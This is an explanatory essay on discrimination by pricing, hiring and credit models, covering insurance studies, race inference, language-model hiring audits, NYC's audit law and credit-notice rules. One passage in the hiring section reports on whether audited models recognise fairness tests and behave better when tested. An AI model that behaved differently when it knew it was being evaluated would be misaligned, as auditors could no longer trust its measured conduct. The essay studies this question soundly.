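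The method also does not make average premiums equal across groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the trait adds nothing once the insurer knows two permitted characteristics. The first, say mileage, determines the expected cost. The second affects only how widely claims vary around it. A price based on mileage alone involves no proxying, yet it fails three common tests of group fairness. Premiums differ between groups because mileage correlates slightly with the trait. Premiums also differ between groups among people with the same claims, and the spread of claims differs between groups among people with the same premium. If a regulator required premiums to be independent of the trait, one insurer could use mileage while a rival with a different mix of customers could not. A gap in average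 premiums is therefore weak evidence of proxying by itself.

The formula takes the best estimates as given, which is a more serious limitation for small groups. If an insurer has claims from only forty members of a group, its estimate for them may be badly wrong, and averaging will not correct it. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such errors from their definition of discrimination.

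Even with perfect estimates, the method does not help the Asian driver with the red car from the first section. Suppose red cars cost £500 to insure when the driver is not Asian and £300 when the driver is. Asian drivers are 10% of all customers but 20% of those with red cars. The trait-blind price for a red car is 0.8 × £500 + 0.2 × £300 = £460. The discrimination-free price is 0.9 × £500 + 0.1 × £300 = £480. The correction increases his overcharge by £20 because it ignores the higher share of Asian drivers among those with red cars, but still charges both groups the same price for a red car. Only a price that depended on ethnicity, or on some permitted characteristic that separated the two groups, would match the cost of insuring him.

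### Premiums and claims by neighbourhood

For most real portfolios, researchers have to use averages by area. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares premiums with claims in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states that supplied claims data by zip code. To keep the driver constant, it uses quotes for a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean record, excellent credit and a Toyota Camry. It fits one curve relating premiums to average claims per insured car for mostly minority zip codes, and another for the rest.

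In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10% more in minority zip codes than in other zip codes with similar claims. In the other three states, the gap appeared only in the zip codes with the highest claims, where 9 of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California charged over 10% more. In Chicago, insurers paid out $172 per car in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in the whiter Lake View, but Geico quoted the same safe driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

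Insurers answered that they do not collect data on race and that their prices follow risk. California's insurance department objected that one company's claims in a zip code can differ a good deal from the industry average, the only figure ProPublica had. ProPublica could check this for one insurer, Nationwide, which had published its own losses. The gap in premiums at a Nationwide subsidiary was 21% with those figures, compared with 14% with the state's.

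That check is weaker than it looks, because random error in the claims data can create such a gap. Suppose true costs average $150 per car in white zip codes and $250 in minority ones, and half the variation in recorded costs is chance. If one zip code of each type has recorded costs of $200, the best estimate of the true cost is $175 for the white zip code and $225 for the minority one. An insurer with better data would therefore charge 29% more in the minority zip code without considering race. A single company has fewer claims than the whole industry, so its figures are probably noisier, which could by itself widen the gap from 14% to 21%. ProPublica acknowledged that its curves fitted poorly and took this as a sign that premiums are only weakly related to risk, but noisy claims data would produce the same poor fit. The Chicago comparison has a related weakness, since the claims come from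 every driver in the area and the quotes are for one careful driver.

ProPublica found a more specific mechanism in California's rules on sparse data. An insurer there needs claims from at least 6,000 accidents before it can rely on its own figures for a zip code. If it has fewer, it must add the state's data, and if that is still not enough, it may group the zip code with neighbouring ones. The companies with the largest gaps all grouped zip codes this way. Grouping often gave risky rural zip codes, which tend to be whiter, a lower risk than the state's estimate. The shortage of data therefore seems to have lowered prices for mostly white customers, but not for their neighbours in areas with more data. In credit, by contrast, a thin file usually counts against the borrower.

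### Two regulators with insurers' own data

Regulators can demand records that reporters cannot get. In Washington, D.C., the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) collected premiums and losses for 2019 to 2021 from 23 motor insurers, according to its announcement of the draft results (DISB, 2024). The main analysis in DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* covers policies with one car and one driver. Insurers did not know their customers' race, so it was inferred from names and addresses.

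Average annual premiums in the District of Columbia were $705 for white drivers, $722 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers, $849 for Hispanic drivers and $1,031 for Black drivers. The $326 gap between Black and white drivers fell only to $271 after the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) accounted for age, sex, type of policy, driving record, claims history and other factors. Postcodes probably don't explain the gap, because the District has long prohibited insurers from pricing by territory. DISB suspects credit-based insurance scores and discounts for homeowners, but it did not collect data on either. No insurer reported checking whether its rating factors correlated with race.

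Insurers base their case on another DISB finding, that average losses were 2.38 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers, while premiums were only 1.46 times as high. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry quickly took the study as confirmation that its pricing was not unfairly discriminatory. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, called the methodology flawed and said that insurers match rates to risk. DISB maintains that there is no evidence that Black drivers drive worse, and wants to investigate whether roads and other local conditions account for the claims. Both positions could be correct, because careful drivers can still be expensive to insure if they drive on dangerous roads.

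The loss figures contradict the claim that Black drivers as a group pay more than they cost, but they do not rule out proxies. In the postcode example, trait-blind pricing charges group B £168 on average and group A £132. Group B therefore pays 1.27 times as much and causes twice the losses. This is the same pattern as in Washington, even though every price difference in the example comes from a proxy. Low-cost customers who live among high-cost ones have grounds for complaint in that example, but group averages hide them.

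In December 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a larger study, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. It analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. The study had no data on customers' ethnicity, so it used census figures for areas of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Premiums rose steeply with the share of minority residents, but so did claims. In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the difference in premiums was almost £300 before any adjustment. Adjusting for expected claims, age, type of policy and whether the area was urban reduced it to £28, on a premium of £627.

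This is much smaller than the £307 gap that the charity Citizens Advice estimated from 20,495 people who sought debt advice. That estimate compared individuals by their own ethnicity, which the FCA could not do, but it did not account for claims or location. The FCA's result is better evidence that premiums in minority areas broadly match the cost of claims there.

It is weaker evidence on proxies, because the expected claims used in the adjustment came from the insurers' own models. If a model overestimates the cost of some customers, the adjustment treats the overestimate as real risk. Barakov and colleagues also looked at actual claims and generally found the same trend, although far more of those records were missing. But Northside would pass that check too, because its customers do cost £180 on average, and the average doesn't show that the member of group A costs £100.

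### Guessing race from a name and an address

DISB's results also depend on how well insurers can infer race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the racial mix of people with a given surname and where each racial group lives:

chance of belonging to group r = (share of the surname's holders in r) × (share of all members of r who live in the area), divided by the sum of the same product over all groups.

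Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area contains 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 0.03)/(0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or about 67%. DISB used a newer version, BIFSG, which adds the first name. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption fails when, for example, relatives with the same surname live near each other.

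Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG against the race that North Carolina voters reported when they registered. They assigned each of 1,851,858 licensed drivers in the 100 zip codes with the most voters the average quote for their age, sex and zip code. The quotes were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Racial differences in these premiums can therefore come only from location, age and sex, and the premiums are not estimates of what people actually pay.

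The researchers assigned each voter to the most likely group. The labels were correct for 81% of voters overall but only 65% of Black voters, and they misidentified 32% of Black voters as white. The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of wrong labels alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
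| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their true group and then compared the guessed groups. About 22% of the people whom the method labelled Black were white, so that group's average was only $2.08 above the true white average. The group labelled white included 140,072 Black voters, among others, and its average was $0.37 above the true white average. The measured gap was the difference, $1.71, which was about a third less than the true gap because wrong labels made the groups look more alike.

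With the actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters was instead 29% too large, because BIFSG tends to assign people to the largest group where they live. It labels many Black residents of white areas as white and many white residents of Black areas as Black. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had beyond the statewide proportion, BIFSG counted about 122. The guessed groups are therefore more segregated than the real ones, which makes price differences between areas look more like differences between races.

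After adjustment for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of the zip code, the gap for Black voters still differed between the two methods, at $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with guessed race. The adjusted gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were almost the same under both methods. Even after accounting for each zip code's racial mix and economic conditions, Xin and colleagues found that the labelling errors correlated with unexplained differences in premiums. That result comes from only 100 zip codes, and for Black voters it was only just significant at the 5% level.

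The paper proves that wrong labels reduce the measured differences between groups if errors in opposite directions cancel out. In North Carolina the errors did not fully cancel out, because the method labelled 140,072 Black voters white but only 82,036 white voters Black. The direct calculation still showed that wrong labels shrank the differences. The inflation probably depends more on the setting, because location was one of only three things that could change the premium. In Washington, where insurers cannot price by territory, the shrinkage might outweigh the inflation, but credit scores also differ between neighbourhoods. DISB's $271 could therefore be too low or too high. Blattner and Nelson's mortgage results are uncertain in the same way, since they also relied on names and addresses.

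Xin and colleagues conclude that a test that uses guessed race should prompt further investigation rather than settle whether an insurer discriminates. Insurers could ask customers their race, but many customers would rather not answer. Zhang and colleagues propose having an intermediary hold the data, which would avoid guessing without giving the insurer each person's race. Other statisticians calculate the range of disparities compatible with the guesses. This shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but the range may be too wide to act on.

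### Colorado's rules

A Colorado law from July 2021 prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The law also applies to models built on such data and requires insurers to test them.

The rules in force mainly concern governance. Colorado's regulation has covered life insurers since November 2023 and private motor and health insurers since October 2025. Each insurer must have a written framework overseen by its board, keep an inventory of its external data and models, document how it tests for unfair discrimination, and report to the state's Division of Insurance. The regulation does not require a particular statistical test, so an insurer can comply using one it designed itself.

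The Division proposed a standard test for life insurance underwriting in September 2023, and Xin and colleagues still describe it as a draft in 2026. Every year, insurers would infer each applicant's race with BIFSG, then compare approvals and premiums between groups after adjusting for the type and size of the policy, age, sex and tobacco use. If a difference was statistically significant and larger than a set threshold, the insurer would have to find out which external data contributed to it.

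Life insurers objected that the draft was too rigid. In June 2024 their trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers, proposed an alternative that would let insurers choose the control variables and would compare people with the same model output. Comparing people this way would make the test nearly useless for finding proxies inside a model. In the postcode example, everyone with a model output of £180 pays £180 regardless of group, so the test would find no disparity. It could still detect an underwriter who treated two applicants differently after the model had scored them the same.

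The Division's draft also has gaps. It covers race and ethnicity but not the law's other protected traits, and it does not extend to motor or health insurance. It compares approvals and prices across groups but not the accuracy of the predictions, so it could flag an accurate model and pass one whose errors about many individuals cancelled out. Life insurers would struggle to measure that accuracy anyway, because most of the people they insure will not die for decades. A large disparity may also not reach statistical significance when a group has only a few dozen applicants.

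New York chose a looser approach in July 2024. Its financial regulator encourages insurers to assess whether their use of external data and AI disproportionately harms protected groups, and lets them use accepted statistical methods to infer who belongs to those groups. It does not prescribe a test or expect insurers to collect more data on protected traits for this assessment. Two insurers with identical prices could therefore choose different methods and reach opposite conclusions about whether those prices discriminate.

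## Hiring: audits with matched applications

Employers don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed, so researchers have few outcomes against which to check a hiring model. Most instead give the model pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of race, sex or caste, usually the name. Recent language models tend to pass these tests or slightly favour the groups that human recruiters have disfavoured. But a model can ignore names and still misjudge people because of their school, dialect or a gap between jobs.

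### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known case of a hiring model that learned proxies for sex comes from a news report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project. They said an Amazon team had been building software since 2014 to score CVs from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developer and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

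Goodman writes in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that the company's software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team, and candidates from certain women's colleges. Both are proxies for sex, so the software did not need applicants' sex as an input. It is unclear from the reports why the model used these proxies. If it learned to find people like those Amazon had already hired, the label was at fault, because the word "women's" may have predicted that target quite accurately. If the target was closer to real ability, the more likely cause is that the data included too few women for the model to learn which of them were good candidates.

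Amazon published no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell which it was. According to Arab News' copy of the report (2018), the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. The tool was apparently bad at judging men too, so it is a poor guide to how a finished commercial product would behave.

### Changing only the name

A matched-application audit can test for discrimination without knowing which applicants should have been hired. The researcher writes two applications with the same education, experience and skills, and puts a name common among Black Americans on one and a name common among white Americans on the other. A fair recruiter should treat them alike, so a consistent difference in the responses must come from the name. But names are also associated with class and nationality, so the difference is not purely an effect of race.

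Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the two main American experiments. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applications with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names in Boston and Chicago, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported on roughly 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Among applications to the same employer for the same type of job, the callback rate was 1.6 points higher for white names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives a gap of 2.1 points for the same experiment, presumably without that adjustment. Employers called back about a quarter of all applicants, so applications with Black names lost about one callback in sixteen by the first figure, or one in twelve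 by the second.

### Fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of recruiters. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in total. Each model read one advertisement and one profile at a time and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table gives the results for two families of models.

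| Model | Released | Gap in invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | none detected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | none detected |

Only one of the 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names, and it did so by about as much as the human recruiters. Nine models favoured Black names, although two of those results were weak enough to be due to chance, and the other four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

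Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias after initial training overshot at first and then improved. This explanation fits the results for the OpenAI models, but the audit did not test it and included only one model from 2023. The two Llama models came out four months apart and differ in size, so the difference between their results may be unrelated to age.

The average gaps also don't show how often a name changes the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is its 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its 3.01-point gap implies that it invited only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and only the white candidate in about 1,460. A model whose answers changed equally often in each direction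 would have no gap, even if many of its rejections depended on a name. Some of these changes are probably noise, because hosted models can answer the same question differently even on settings meant to prevent it.

Several audits from 2024 found penalties against minority applicants. In one, described by Keita and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to women. Those results are now dated, because OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, which many of the early studies used, and recent audits do not find a general penalty against Black applicants. The newer results may not apply to an employer whose supplier still uses an old model.

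### How the test affects the answer

Audits of similar models have often disagreed, and one suspected reason is that they put the question in different forms. In an experiment on charitable aid, language models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants.

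Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three fields and three forms of question. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of them would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none was significant. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the racial gap was 0.2 points, and its confidence interval extended no further than half a point in either direction.

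To check whether their test could have missed a real difference, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of half a place as 0.48, but could not reliably detect a gap of a tenth of a place. With 12,000 extra entries in the hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty against Black applicants larger than about a twentieth of a place. The results for lending and triage were less precise, so a penalty of the size reported for charitable aid could exist there.

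These results are hard to reconcile with the preferences for Black names that Gao and colleagues found. The two studies have only one Qwen model in common, and they used different applications. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring profiles, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of job and profile, so they probably had many more borderline cases.

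An applicant's position in the list mattered about as much as their demographic group. The first of four applicants gained 0.11 places on average, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, but the study was too small to establish that position has the larger effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. Given two CVs, all four models tested chose the better one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first.

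If an employer enters applications in alphabetical order, this sensitivity to order could disadvantage particular ethnic groups, since surnames starting with some letters are more common in some groups than others. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the rankings would remove most of the problem with little extra effort.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one CV under four names, the models always ranked the four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and chose that answer every time from a list of options. But the models also tied every set of CVs that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. They may therefore have been giving identical CVs identical ranks rather than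 hiding a preference. Either way, such a transparent test cannot measure a preference.

The researchers therefore hid the names among CVs of different quality, and only 2% of the models' descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias. None did for single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used. Models recognising the test is therefore unlikely to explain much of Gao and colleagues' results, though bare instructions may still make a model more careful than it would be in real hiring. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

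Even careful auditors can fail to match applications properly. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, a change in the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the schedule had assigned weaker CVs to Black names. When the researchers compared the same CVs, the effect was 0.01 points.

### Salaries and caste

Two audits from November 2026 extend the method beyond invitations to interview and beyond American racial categories. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs, in twelve versions that covered two sexes and six ethnic groups. They tested each model in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. The male version received a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715. Differences between ethnic groups were much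 less consistent.

Besides the different names, the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". To separate the two effects, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and combined each set of names with each set of words. For DeepSeek in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.47%, and the male-coded words raised it by another 1.03%. Across four models and both roles, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four of eight cases, and the wording in all eight. An employer that deleted names would remove only part of the gap. The four models were GPT-4o-mini and other fairly old systems, so the result is better evidence about wording than about current models. Some of the phrases, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", also describe different jobs.

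To test the effect of caste, Roy and colleagues wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India and gave them either surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes or other surnames. The Indian constitution protects these groups because of their long exclusion. Four models scored each version out of 100, and the type of surname had no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting. This adds to mixed evidence from 2025. One Indian study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another, which varied names in interview transcripts, found no significant effect.

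Individual scores could differ widely. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar", a name in the protected group, and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy", although both had scored 85 on the complete CV. For a legal job, another model scored the name in the protected group 23 points higher. These examples are weak evidence of caste bias because the researchers picked them afterwards from a very large number of comparisons, but they do suggest that scores can be unstable when an applicant's record is incomplete.

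The models had nevertheless learned some associations between caste and work. When asked to invent names for people in various occupations, they used protected-group surnames for 8% to 11% of them, compared with about 29% of the Indian population. These associations did not appear in the scores in this experiment. With American-style names, only one of the four models, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave significantly different scores to several groups.

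The same study shows a weakness of audits that compare only yes-or-no decisions. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV, Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist it for only two of the 14 jobs, although the score it gave the CV out of 100 fell for all of them. A model that approves nearly everyone will show no racial gap in its decisions, because it hardly distinguishes between applicants. An auditor should check that the model responds to a missing qualification before testing its response to a name.

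### What a change of name misses

A hiring model that marks down gaps between jobs would misjudge seasonal workers, the same error that the lender's employment record caused. Both versions of a seasonal worker's CV contain the same gaps, so the model would mark both down equally and pass the audit. Matched applications can detect a response to a group label, but they hold constant the features a shortcut would depend on, so even perfect results would not settle the main dispute about shortcuts and thin data.

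An audit that gave both candidates the same college would also have missed that Amazon's tool marked down graduates of women's colleges. Researchers have tested some other signals directly. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower after the researchers added awards related to disability, and another in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. Both findings are old for this field, and current models may behave differently. Disability deserves more attention than it gets, because experiments on human recruiters have found discrimination against disabled applicants at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

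An auditor could vary a career gap in the same way as a name, but the result would be harder to interpret. A name should make no difference, so any consistent effect is a fault, whereas a long gap may be relevant for some jobs and some people. Showing that a model misjudges seasonal workers requires knowing how well they do the job, and the employer knows this only about those it hired.

Unlike the chatbots in these experiments, many commercial systems turn a CV and a job description into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank candidates by how similar their list is to the job's. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup tested a ranker of this type on 100 invented candidates and five jobs, adding signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability.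 Average scores and places on the shortlist stayed within the team's tolerances for every signal. Two measures of the ranking's order gave borderline warnings, but so did one measurement on the neutral CVs, which suggests that the signals did not cause some of the instability. The results are mildly reassuring about the technique, though the team did not test a product on the market.

### New York City's published audits

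New York City tried to get evidence about the tools that employers use. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by race and sex or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum standard, so an employer can publish very unequal results and keep using the tool.

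Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. An audit can cover many groups, some of them tiny, so a low ratio for one of them can easily be due to chance. The low ratios all involved race or combinations of race and sex, and White applicants were not always the favoured group.

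Missing data makes the other results uncertain too. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known Black applicants and 55% of the group with the highest selection rate, a ratio of 0.91. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 50/150 to 100/150, and the ratio anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They recognise that this assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the missing people among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

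Some audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, or use test data when there are too few real applicants. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. The comparison with the median can also miss differences in who gets interviewed. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one of them almost never gets an interview.

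Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The others were not necessarily breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their software that an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

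The New York State Comptroller then audited how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025 he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's figures, given in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, show that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while his auditors found at least 17. They also show that the city received two complaints in two years. Applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so the low number of complaints does not show that they were satisfied. The city has promised improvements, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm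 that carries out such bias audits itself.

### One vendor, many employers

An audit of one employer's tool cannot show what happens to a person who applies to several employers that use the same supplier. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one qualified applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model and the same data, they reject the same people, so one in ten is rejected by all five, even though the total number of mistakes is the same.

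Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analysed this situation, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In their model, each firm chooses between a more accurate ranking that other firms also use and a less accurate one of its own. A shared ranking removes the chance that a second firm will notice a good candidate the first one missed. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that even models that aren't identical would concentrate rejections on the same people if they shared components.

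*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Employers usually rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

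This system does not use names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A pooled audit hides this because opposite gaps cancel out. For example, if the software recommends 80% of white and 50% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 70% for another, the overall rates can be equal. New York's rules allow this pooling. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the extent of the problem is uncertain.

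The training method could easily create shortcuts. If the current staff share a taste for risk, perhaps because a former manager liked it, the model will reward risk-taking whether or not it helps with the job. A group of fifty employees may also include very few members of a minority. But the study did not measure how well the games predict performance, so it cannot show that the rejected applicants would have been good at the work.

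The models repeatedly rejected the same people. On average, they turned down 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This calculation is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

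Reuse of the same model was a small part of the cause, because although different employers shared 42 of the models, few applicants were assessed by the same one at two companies. More often, different models produced similar outputs from the same game results. Pymetrics kept and reused those results for 330 days, so one bad session could count in every application that pymetrics screened during that time.

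For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reexamined the 83,000 applications sent by Kline, Rose and Walters. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection may be distinctive of employers sharing a single supplier. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the applications were fictitious and designed to be equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different supplier. A better test would follow the same real people through several suppliers' systems.

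A simulation gives some reason to doubt that the people rejected everywhere were simply unemployable. It ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. People apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, however. When the simulation limited applicants to positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation meant only that a recruiter would see the application.

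## What the law entitles a rejected applicant to know and to contest

Five rights would help a rejected applicant: to know that a model was involved, to get reasons, to see the data, to correct it, and to have a person review the decision. US federal law does not grant all five in any of the three fields of credit, insurance and hiring. A job applicant who does badly in the same online screening games for ten employers may never learn that a model scored them. Someone refused by an American lender is better off because the lender must send reasons, but neither applicant can usually get the decision reviewed.

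### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that turns down an application must state its specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a limit. The details are in Regulation B, a rule written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and the CFPB's circular on complex models, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), sets out the main ones. A lender must give the principal factors it actually used, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car. Citing its internal policy or a score below the cut-off is not enough. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted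 against the applicant.

Lenders have some freedom in choosing which factors to list. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. For example, the woman from the first section, who has 14 months of credit history and owes 80% of her card limit, might get 10 points for length of history and 20 for card use.

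| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 45 | 35 |
| Card use | 20 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The first method identifies her main problem as card use, which she could fix in a few months, while the second identifies it as length of history, which will improve only with time. Both notices would comply. The choice of method matters more when a model has hundreds of inputs, because the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the method then determines which factors she is told about.

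When a lender relies on a credit bureau's file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. These factors explain the bureau's score rather than the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. The applicant can get a free copy of the file and dispute errors, which the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. If the dispute succeeds, the bureau corrects the file, but neither statute requires the lender to reopen the application, so the applicant has to apply again.

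Even an accurate notice can leave a shortcut in place. In the earlier lending example, a notice citing "length of employment" would be truthful, but the lender would not have to add that this factor predicts repayment poorly for seasonal workers or that cash flow would predict it better. The applicant would have to use discrimination law to challenge the rule itself.

### Two withdrawn circulars

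In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons for adverse decisions even when their models were too complex to supply them, and that failing to understand their own models was no defence. A lender that used an approximation to explain its model had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when the real reason was different. For example, a lender that cut a credit limit because of where someone shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

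The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Under the notice of withdrawal, this step is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB must not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

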